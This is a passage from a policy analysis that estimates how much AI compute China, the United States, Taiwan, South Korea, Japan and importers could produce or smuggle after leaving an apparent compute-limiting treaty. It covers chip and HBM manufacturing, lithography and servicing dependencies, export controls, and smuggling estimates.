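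Running a finished model is easier than training one. The work has two stages, and Huawei designed a version of the 950 for each. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so the 950PR's slow memory barely slows it down. During decode, the chip produces the answer one piece at a time and repeatedly rereads the model from memory. The 950DT is designed for this stage and has two and a half times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

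Training might suit the 950PR better than this division suggests, because training also processes long stretches of text at once. But developers now do much of their training by having the model write answers and rewarding the good ones, and writing answers is decode, so a sprint would need both kinds of chip.

An estimate can account for these problems by lowering the utilisation. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM (about 120,000 H100e) would do 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at the standard useful speed, but only 1.9 × 10^26 if poor software halved that speed. A failed run like DeepSeek's would contribute nothing. Because DeepSeek's run is only one attempt, an analyst should calculate all three cases. A new attempt might go better, since the 950 can run code written in the style used for Nvidia chips, which earlier Ascends could not.

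Chinese chips would help a sprint even if nobody trained a large model on them. China's stock includes many Nvidia chips, some of which run models for users. Each new Ascend chip that takes over this work frees an Nvidia chip for training. For the first year or two, this may be the best use of domestic production.

### Did export controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics of American export controls argue that the controls gave China a reason to build what it used to buy. CXMT's HBM is good evidence for this. Reuters reports that the company went ahead with production at yields as low as 20 percent because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere, even though its product will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. Few of them would buy it if SK Hynix could sell to them freely. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and reached limited production about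 two years later.

China's progress extends beyond HBM. In September 2026 CXMT announced volume production of ordinary memory with features about as fine as those of the leading Korean and American makers. It makes this memory without EUV machines, by exposing the same layer four times (虎嗅网, *长鑫科技G5宣布量产，看点何在？*, 2026). Its share of world revenue from computer memory rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year, according to 李. Chip scarcity could also improve software, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then fix. Some technology now flows from China to South Korea. 林 cites South Korean reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have licensed a wafer-bonding method from YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, and that Beijing is considering export controls on it.

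Chinese firms advanced under controls, but we can't tell from these facts how far they would have got without them. CXMT gained market share during a worldwide memory shortage, which Morgan Stanley puts at about 17 percent of demand in 2026, and a shortage helps any maker with capacity to spare. As recently as July, TechNews' *記憶體三大原廠鬆口氣？* (2026) noted that the investment plans in CXMT's stock market filing included no HBM equipment. Progress has been slowest where the controls are tightest, in HBM and in the densest processors. Epoch AI concludes that controls have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

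Both sides can be partly right, since controls can reduce the total number of chips China has while increasing the number it makes. Without the controls, Huawei would presumably have kept buying from TSMC and Samsung, as its rush to stockpile suggests. China would then have more chips but fewer factories of its own when a cutoff began. If it kept training for only a year or two after that, a large stock of chips would help it more than growing production, so the earlier controls probably work in the coalition's favour. They might not if it kept training for five years or longer.

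### The United States: the best designs, made elsewhere

Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic, now common for running models, almost seven times as fast as an Ascend 950. But Nvidia owns no chip factory and depends on TSMC and the three big HBM makers. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because supply is short. If the United States withdrew from the treaty, it would keep the chip designs and the engineers who made them, but would have to get dies, memory and packaging at home.

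Some dies would be available from domestic factories. The government could seize TSMC's factory in Arizona, and Intel has advanced factories of its own. The Arizona plant opened with an older process than Nvidia's newest chips use, so at first it would make earlier models. Moving a current design to Intel would mean redrawing much of it for a different process, which usually takes more than a year. Intel also has packaging lines in the country.

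Memory would be the part in short supply. Micron, an American company, had 18 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. Nvidia alone uses about 52 percent of the world's HBM. If revenue is a fair guide to quantity, Micron's whole output would support about a third of Nvidia's production, or 2 million accelerators a year, equivalent to about 8 million H100e. That would be nine times Huawei's total for 2026, including what Huawei makes with foreign parts.

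But Micron makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, and the coalition would control those plants. American plants alone might supply almost no HBM in the first year. American designers could use slower memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR, but they would have to redesign their chips for it. The figure of 8 million is therefore a ceiling, which the country might approach only after Micron had built and equipped new factories at home.

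The United States had about 14 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025, so an American sprint would run almost entirely on chips already installed. Home production would start to matter only in the third or fourth year, if the sprint lasted that long.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

These three, by contrast, own much of the world's chip production but have few accelerators installed, so what they could make alone matters more. The table shows what each has on its own soil, with the United States for comparison.

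| State | Processor dies | HBM | Advanced packaging | First missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some, from Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant | Very little | Some | HBM |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's supply | Only from Micron's plants | Most of the world's supply | HBM |
| South Korea | Some, from Samsung | Most of the world's supply | Some, from Samsung | Proven accelerator designs |
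| Japan | None in volume | Only from Micron's plant in Hiroshima | Some | Processor dies |

Taiwan could make far more processors than it could use. TSMC holds the masks (the patterned plates for printing each layer) for Nvidia's, Google's and AMD's current chips, so it could keep making them without asking those companies. But Taiwan would run short of memory within weeks or months, depending on how many HBM stacks were waiting at its packaging plants at the cutoff. After that, its output would depend on whether the government could seize Micron's local plants and keep them working. If it could, Taiwan would have a share of Micron's 18 percent of world HBM supply. That share would still be far more than China makes, but most of TSMC's processor capacity would be idle.

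South Korea probably has the most complete industry of the four. SK Hynix and Samsung together earned 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung is the only company that makes advanced processors, HBM and finished packages itself. Rebellions, a South Korean startup, has designed an accelerator that combines a Samsung processor with Samsung memory.

South Korea lacks a chip design that developers have used for very large training runs, as well as the software to support it, so its chips would start with the same handicap as Huawei's. But it could make many of them. If Samsung gave 10,000 wafers a month to dies of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the H100's processor, and half of the roughly 65 dies on each wafer worked, the country would have 3.9 million good dies a year. With an 80 percent packaging yield, and if each die matched an H100, South Korea could add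 about 3 million H100e a year, three times what Huawei might make from Chinese HBM in 2028. Packaging capacity could well keep output below that, and Samsung would need time to prepare the design for production. South Korea would also have to build data centres for the chips.

Japan would make the fewest accelerators in the short run. Chip factories across the world depend on machines from Tokyo Electron, Disco and other Japanese firms, and Micron makes HBM in Hiroshima, but no factory in Japan makes advanced processors in volume. Rapidus, which has heavy government backing, aims to start in 2027 with a process comparable to TSMC's best. Until it succeeds, Japan's output under the rule is zero, however much memory it has. The government could order older and weaker processors from existing plants, but these would need far more electricity for the same work. Because Japan could refuse to sell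 chipmaking machines, it would be much more valuable to a coalition than dangerous as a withdrawing state.

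## Checking whether chip factories can run without foreign machines, parts and materials

The estimates of domestic chip production assume that the factories keep working after the cutoff. But chip factories depend heavily on imports, because foreign companies built most of their machines. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, those machines still need regular calibration, consumables, software updates, repairs and help from the manufacturer's engineers after installation.

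The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), an April draft of the MATCH Act, is a useful guide to the parts that are hardest to replace. The bill would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and the draft gives examples of components that may need export controls, including DUV light sources, optics, lasers, some of the generators that power etching machines, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat by electric charge.

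The table sorts a factory's main imports by how soon production would suffer without them. The times are rough estimates based on shelf lives and usual replacement schedules. No advanced factory that has been producing for years has lost all its foreign suppliers at once.

| Missing supply | When production suffers (estimate) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor engineers | Days on a new line, weeks to months on an established one | They install and tune the machines and fix the hardest faults |
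| Gases and cleaning chemicals | 1 to 3 months | Factories use them constantly and store little |
| Photoresist | 3 to 9 months | This light-sensitive coating spoils in storage |
| Wear parts such as chucks, seals and valves | 3 to 12 months | Each machine uses many, and stocks vary |
| Light sources | 6 to 24 months | Laser chambers wear out after a certain number of pulses |
| Software updates | A year or more, but at once if a licence expires | Installed versions keep running |
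| Optics | Several years | Lenses last a long time, but few firms can replace a damaged one |

Gases are probably less of a danger than their place in the table suggests, because many countries can make them. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which DUV lasers need, until Russia's 2022 invasion stopped its main producers. Chipmakers elsewhere kept producing by drawing on stockpiles and other suppliers.

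Photoresist is a harder problem. Japanese companies make most of the advanced kinds, and a state can't store several years' supply because photoresist spoils. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China's Communist Party, an affiliate of the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier began making chipmaking chemicals such as photoresist in 2022. Switching to even a good substitute would take time, since engineers have to retune each printing step when the resist changes.

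### How DUV machines print patterns finer than their light allows

Lithography deserves the closest look, because China has made less progress in replacing it than in other kinds of machine. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ describes how close the process comes to the optics' resolution limit, and it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

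The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and their aperture is 1.35. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which means a pitch of about 72 nm. TSMC's 5 nm process has metal lines only 28 nm apart. (Names such as "5 nm" are trade labels and don't measure any part of the chip.)

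A factory can close this gap by printing one set of lines and then a second set between them, but the two sets must line up almost perfectly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, even ASML's current flagship DUV machine aligns layers only to within 2.5 nm, or 18 percent of the width of a 14 nm line.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning avoids some of this risk. The factory prints lines 112 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It etches away the original lines and keeps the film on their sides, which leaves two thin walls for every line. Repeating this turns each wall into two, so the walls end up 28 nm apart. Further exposures cut these long walls to the right lengths. SemiAnalysis calculates that the printing step would need a k₁ of only 0.391, so existing DUV machines could do it, though it would cost more than using EUV. SMIC already makes 7 nm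 chips with this method, and Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that Huawei has filed patents on it.

The extra steps take up machine time. ASML's flagship machine can expose 330 wafers an hour, so the machine finishes 110 layers an hour if each layer needs three exposures. The laser also fires three times as many pulses for each finished layer, so it wears out sooner.

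The extra steps in repeated patterning also reduce yield. If the method adds 30 steps and each spoils 0.5 percent of the chips, 86 percent (0.995^30) survive them. If poor maintenance raises the loss to 1 percent a step, only 74 percent survive. Repeated patterning therefore makes a factory more vulnerable to losing its service engineers.

### Chinese lithography machines in late 2026

China has replaced many other foreign tools. Chinese factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, according to industry figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The domestic share was over 40 percent for etching and deposition but only 18 percent for lithography, and most of that domestic lithography equipment was for older chips and packaging. The next table shows China's progress on each kind of lithography equipment.

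| Equipment | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ASML immersion DUV machines in China | In volume production; they print all of China's most advanced chips |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | First small batch, which chipmakers are testing |
| Chinese EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype that makes EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August |
| Langdao Silex EUV light source | Prototype of a single component |

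News reports disagree about how many DUV machines China is making. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* gives a 2026 figure of 12 for another company, Yuliangsheng. Aishengna has reportedly absorbed Yuliangsheng's teams, so adding the two numbers would probably count some machines twice. Both 2026 figures are far below the 131 machines that ASML sold in 2025.

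The machines going to customers are also far from ready to replace ASML's. Tom's Hardware compares the design to an ASML model from 2008 and reports that late deliveries of Japanese components have limited output. According to TNW, Yuliangsheng uses lenses made by Germany's Zeiss, which sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have been bought second-hand. A full cutoff would therefore also slow production of the Chinese machines meant to replace imports.

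EUV is much further away. Former ASML engineers helped build the Shenzhen prototype, which was completed in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation reposted on SemiWiki. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

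The startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts, 40 times as much. If printing speed depended only on power, a machine that normally prints 200 wafers an hour would print five with the Chinese source. An estimate for a two-year sprint should assume no Chinese EUV production, and a five-year estimate should include it only as an optimistic case.

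### Fujian Jinhua, which stopped within months

Fujian Jinhua was a new, state-backed Chinese memory maker with a plant costing more than $5 billion. It was still in trial production on 29 October 2018, when the US government announced that American companies would need a licence to supply it. Within days, engineers from American equipment makers left the plant. United Microelectronics, the Taiwanese partner developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended that work. The Financial Times reported in January 2019 that Jinhua would halt production in March, about five months after the announcement.

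Jinhua is the clearest case of a factory stopping because its suppliers left, and losing American supplies alone was enough to stop it. But it was unusually easy to stop because its engineers had never run the plant at full volume, its process was unfinished, and it had no second factory from which to take parts or people. A state that opened its first advanced factory just before leaving the treaty would be in the same position.

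Established Chinese factories did better when they lost American help. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip production without a licence, and equipment makers again withdrew their staff. SMIC still shipped 7 nm phone chips the following year, and the memory maker YMTC kept expanding. Both companies had experienced engineers who could learn to do much of the work the equipment makers' staff had done.

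McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that advanced Chinese factories could still get essential parts and servicing from the Netherlands and Japan, because those countries had not fully matched the American rules. SMIC's record is therefore good evidence about losing one supplier country but weak evidence about losing all of them.

### Huawei, which took three years to recover

Huawei designs chips but used to have TSMC make its best ones. In May 2020 the US government banned foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, but allowed 120 days' grace for orders already in production. Huawei used the time to stockpile chips, and TSMC made its last deliveries in mid-September.

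Huawei's stock of advanced phone chips lasted about two years. Counterpoint Research found that it had run out by the third quarter of 2022. It lasted that long partly because Huawei sold far fewer phones. Shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, after the company sold its cheaper Honor brand. Its total revenue fell by 29 percent that year. Some of its new flagship phones used chips without 5G from the American company Qualcomm, which had a licence to sell them to Huawei.

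In August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last delivery to Huawei, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The processor was less advanced than the 5 nm one TSMC had supplied. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* notes that TSMC had shipped its own 7 nm process in 2018, and that SMIC's yields were rumoured to be poor, especially for large chips. AI processors are large, so making a working phone processor was only a partial recovery for AI.

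Huawei's recovery may make a state look better able to withstand a cutoff than it would be. Huawei turned to SMIC, whose factories were full of machines from ASML and other foreign companies. If the coalition cut off a whole country, SMIC would lose its foreign suppliers too, and the country would have no other chip industry to turn to.

In other ways a state would do better than Huawei. It could order every factory, university and toolmaker to work on the same problem, whereas Huawei had to persuade or pay them. Its stock of chips would also last longer than the two years Huawei's did, because training doesn't use up accelerators the way selling phones uses up phone chips.

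### China's stockpile of machines

Chinese chipmakers have prepared for a wider cutoff by buying equipment early. The House Select Committee collected sales data from the world's five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2024 China spent $38 billion on their products and services, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue. ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China that year.

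IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 such machines are now thought to be running there. Purchases have since slowed, and according to Tom's Hardware, China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026.

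Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. The widely repeated claim from September 2026 that China has a three-year buffer refers to this stockpile, and appears to come from a Financial Times investigation by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, which TNW summarised. The claim doesn't cover SMIC, which makes the processors, and it includes no figure for the spare parts, photoresist or etching machines that a new line also needs. ASML's engineers normally install the machines, so the two companies might take much longer to get them running without help.

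Still, machines in storage could be a valuable source of parts, and so could many of the machines already running. An AI effort would need few machines, according to a rough calculation using the previous section's wafer counts for Huawei's 950s and CXMT's HBM. Suppose each processor wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, each memory wafer needs 20, and a machine averages 100 exposures an hour after allowing for stoppages, or about 73,000 a month.

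| Product | Wafers a month | Exposures a month | Machines needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei 950 processors | 4,500 | 180,000 | 3 |
| Memory for HBM | 30,000 | 600,000 | 9 |

Even if the machines ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the state would need fewer than 50 of the 300 or more it has. Some of the 300 are too old or imprecise for this work, but a government willing to do without new phones and cars could close many ordinary production lines and strip their machines for parts. This would leave it short of simple chips, including some that AI servers need.

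Stripping some machines for spare parts would help least with parts that wear out at about the same rate in every machine, such as laser chambers, and it can't supply photoresist. So the first serious shortage might well be of a material or a small part, while hundreds of lithography machines still worked.

### What suppliers may service now, and the MATCH Act

ASML still services machines in China. Under the rules in force around the start of 2026, it could do basic maintenance but could not make upgrades that significantly improved performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Chinese factories also hire independent engineers and buy parts on the grey market to repair and improve older machines.

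In 2024, Alan Estevez, who then ran US export controls, said there was "no point in" trying to restrict routine servicing of chipmaking machines that Chinese companies could do on their own, but he wanted allies to stop servicing certain key components (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). His comments suggest that ending all servicing would damage factories gradually, as difficult repairs piled up.

Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested a faster decline, in which SMIC's advanced machines might become inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and spare parts. The machines were still producing chips in 2026, but ASML had continued to maintain them, so the prediction hasn't been tested.

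The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would come closer to the cutoff in this scenario. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines and some etching machines to all of China. It would also restrict exports, servicing and technical support to factories run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. If the Netherlands and Japan didn't adopt similar rules, the United States could apply its own to their companies' machines.

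Congress has weakened the servicing restrictions in the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The March draft called for allies to deny licences for servicing at the listed factories. The April text kept the licence requirement but dropped the instruction to refuse. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in early December that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Allies would have 150 days to comply, down from 240 in the April text.

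The bill is not yet law. Congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, but Senator Ruben Gallego said it might need changes and be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch government is lobbying against it. An estimate made now should therefore assume that Chinese factories will have well-maintained machines when a cutoff begins.

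Any delay before the rules apply also gives Chinese companies time to buy more. Under the April text, the deadline can be extended only if officials explain how they will prevent stockpiling. A treaty's notice period would likewise give a state time to stockpile parts and materials.

Critics of the bill argue that ending maintenance could backfire, because Chinese engineers would take the machines apart and copy them. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that restrictions could also speed up Chinese toolmakers, much as critics say earlier controls sped up CXMT's work on HBM. But Lin estimates that the Chinese DUV machines factories are testing now will take several years to approach ASML's productivity, which is too late for a two-year sprint.

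### How much a failing factory would change the estimate

An analyst can allow for all this by calculating three cases. China could add about 400,000 H100e in a year using domestic HBM, according to the estimate in the previous section. The table is based on the assumption that China could keep up that rate if its factories kept working normally.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
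|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factories run normally | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Output halves after the first year | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Production stops after five months, as at Jinhua | 170,000 | 170,000 | 170,000 |

After one year, the best and worst cases differ by 230,000 H100e, or about 12 percent of the 2 million that China had at the end of 2025. After three years, the gap is about half of that stock. Whether the factories can keep running therefore matters little over one year but becomes important in a longer contest.

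The middle case seems most reasonable for China. Its engineers have years of experience with the machines and have already lost American support once, and the state would have many machines to strip for parts. It could also take over ASML's maintenance and refurbishment site in Beijing, described in Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger*, along with any parts and local staff there. But the halving is only a guess, and a shortage of photoresist could bring the fall forward to the first year.

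Taiwan and South Korea might do worse, despite their better factories, because they rely on EUV machines, which need more support from ASML than DUV machines do. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could remotely disable the EUV machines at TSMC. If it did, Taiwan would immediately lose the ability to make its newest chips and would have to return to older DUV processes.

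The United States would start with more of the supply chain at home. The equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California. American factories would still run short of Japanese photoresist and could not replace Zeiss optics. Japan's factories might keep running longest, because Japan produces photoresist and its own companies Nikon and Canon make DUV machines. But those factories don't yet make advanced processors.

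## Allowing for smuggling, divided suppliers and retaliation

No chip cutoff has yet stopped every shipment, so a withdrawing state will probably get some chips from smugglers. It could get many more from a supplier country that refuses to join the cutoff or gives in to pressure. Most of the evidence on smuggling comes from China, where buyers have wanted banned American chips since 2022.

### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

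Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from the chips reaching buyers in China.

The first estimate starts from known diversions. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up almost 90 percent of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that about 50,000 chips are missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Both are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduced the count before allowing for the smuggling nobody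 has noticed:

total = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The share of smuggled chips that is detected is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, for example, the total smuggled would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and about 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of about 530,000.

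The second estimate is based on resale inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal and journalists have interviewed sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. If 75 sellers each sold 1,800 chips a year and handled 82 percent of the trade, the total would be about 165,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure for 2024. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e through 2025. The upper end is as high as 2.3 million because a few very large sellers could account for much of the trade.

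Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the diversions because they involve specific quantities. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's range. Both estimates relied partly on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

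The 660,000 H100e are already in China, so if it withdrew they would belong in its starting stock and not in its future supply. The yearly flow is more useful for estimating how many chips would leak in during a cutoff. Epoch AI's central estimates of that flow are 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

### Customs records and grey-market prices

In September 2026 Epoch AI checked its work against trade data. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. The Supermicro case implies a price of about $18,000 per H100e before any mark-up. At that price, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the median estimate.

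Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, though. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Malaysia and sent to China through a third country could therefore create a gap in the records without any smuggling. Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers contain AI chips because those from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server.

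They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all years through 2025 combined. The true number is probably lower, since prices have changed and some of the servers may contain ordinary processors or chips that the United States had licensed. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records, and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

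Smuggled Nvidia chips have usually cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s came to $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion. Many governments could afford that in an emergency, but they would have more trouble finding that many chips for sale.

Memory prices have risen much faster. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in the year to November 2026. At that price, the memory in an accelerator with eight units would cost about $32,000. Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled units, but the number may be large, because Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT,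 will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Both Korean companies say they follow the export rules.

Huawei's customers also pay more for finished chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950DT cost over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, after its price rose 20 to 50 percent in two months. A 950DT has about half an H100's computing power, so that is roughly $75,000 per H100e. A smuggled H100 at $50,000 would still be cheaper.

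### Would as many chips leak under a treaty?

A treaty that tracked every chip would make smuggling harder. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could check chips against the register, and they would have fewer new ones to follow if the Council capped production. Countries on smuggling routes would have a duty to help. Today the United States has to ask them, as when it asked Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment, according to Fortune (2025).

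Recent events suggest that stricter rules can work quickly. The US rule of 19 November 2026 also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster. Nanos and colleagues report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

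Smuggling is easier to detect than to stop. Once investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they may trace years of earlier shipments, but those chips are already in use. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes the seizure in June of 72 servers, worth about 0.1 percent of the $11 billion trade that Nanos and colleagues estimate for the year. A treaty register would have the same weakness, since an inspector who finds an empty rack knows that the chips are gone but can't recover them.

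Demand would also be stronger after a treaty exit. When the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China from April to July 2025, smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips there, according to the Financial Times. A government racing to train advanced AI after leaving the treaty could pay more than any company and use its intelligence services to help smuggle chips. Sets of up to 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would be an obvious target.

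Enforcement also depends on politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency responsible. The department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in late November, after months of delay. A similar delay would take up much of a one-year sprint.

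A simple way to estimate leaks under a treaty is to multiply new production by the share that smugglers divert. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, an increase of about 13 million. Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 smuggled H100e is about 3.6 percent of that increase. The table applies the same share to a capped output of 2 million chips a year and compares the result with two cases in which smuggling continues as in 2025.

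| Assumption | Leak per year (H100e) | Compared with China's stock of 2 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same share of a capped output | 70,000 | 4% |
| Same quantity as in 2025 | 480,000 | 24% |
| Top of Epoch AI's range for 2025 | 1.3 million | 65% |

If tracking works, the first row seems a reasonable central case and the second a pessimistic one. Smugglers could match the third row only if tracking failed almost completely or they took chips from existing data centres. A small importer could not expect to smuggle in as many chips as China, because it has fewer buyers and traders. Even so, 70,000 extra chips would increase a fleet of 200,000 by more than a third.

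Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, rather than 6 times, if Washington stopped smuggling, controlled remote access and withdrew licences for H200 sales. If the American total is the same in both cases, those three sources provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. A cutoff would ban remote access and H200 sales, but smuggling would remain.

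### Russia, an importer cut off by many suppliers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others restricted chip sales to Russia. Intel, AMD and Nvidia stopped selling there. TSMC stopped making processors for the Russian designers MCST and Baikal Electronics, which had no domestic factory that could take over. The Russian government estimated that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, left the country that year.

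Ordinary chips kept reaching Russia through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's chip imports rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022. Some of the rise came from higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland calculated that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised prices for export-controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers and 9 percent for others.

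Smaller numbers of AI servers also reached Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers there in five months for about $300 million, or $270,000 each, which was close to the normal price at the time. If each server contained eight H100s, the shipments added about 8,900 chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) described further smuggling to Russia in May 2026.

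No public evidence shows that Russia has built a large AI cluster since the invasion. In November 2024, its fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers was still Chervonenkis, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021 with about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. But owners of smuggled chips have good reason to stay off public lists, so Russia may have larger clusters.

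The leak was therefore small by the standards of leading AI companies, but it would be large under a strict treaty. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 8,900 H100s in one cluster would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just over three days.

Russia's experience could overstate or understate how easily a state could get chips after leaving a treaty. China and India never joined the restrictions on Russia, so it had easier routes to chips than a withdrawing state would have if both belonged to the coalition. But the Russian government needed chips mainly for weapons, which use cheap and common types, and it may not have tried very hard to build AI clusters.

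### Which countries have to take part

A large supplier that stayed out of the cutoff could deliver millions of chips, compared with the thousands a smuggler might deliver. How much one country's refusal to join the cutoff would matter depends on what the withdrawing state lacks. China can make processors but is short of memory, so South Korea, which makes memory, could help it more than almost any other country could. The same memory would be useless to an importer with no chip industry, which would need to buy or rent finished accelerators.

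| Country that refuses to join | What China could still get | What an importer could still get |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia chips already in stock, cloud services, design software | Cloud services and chips already in stock |
| Taiwan | Processors and packaging | AI servers, if it has enough memory |
| South Korea | HBM | Little without processors from elsewhere |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and repairs | Nothing useful for years |
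| Japan | Photoresist and chipmaking machines | Nothing useful for years |
| China | (the withdrawing state) | Huawei chips and cloud services |

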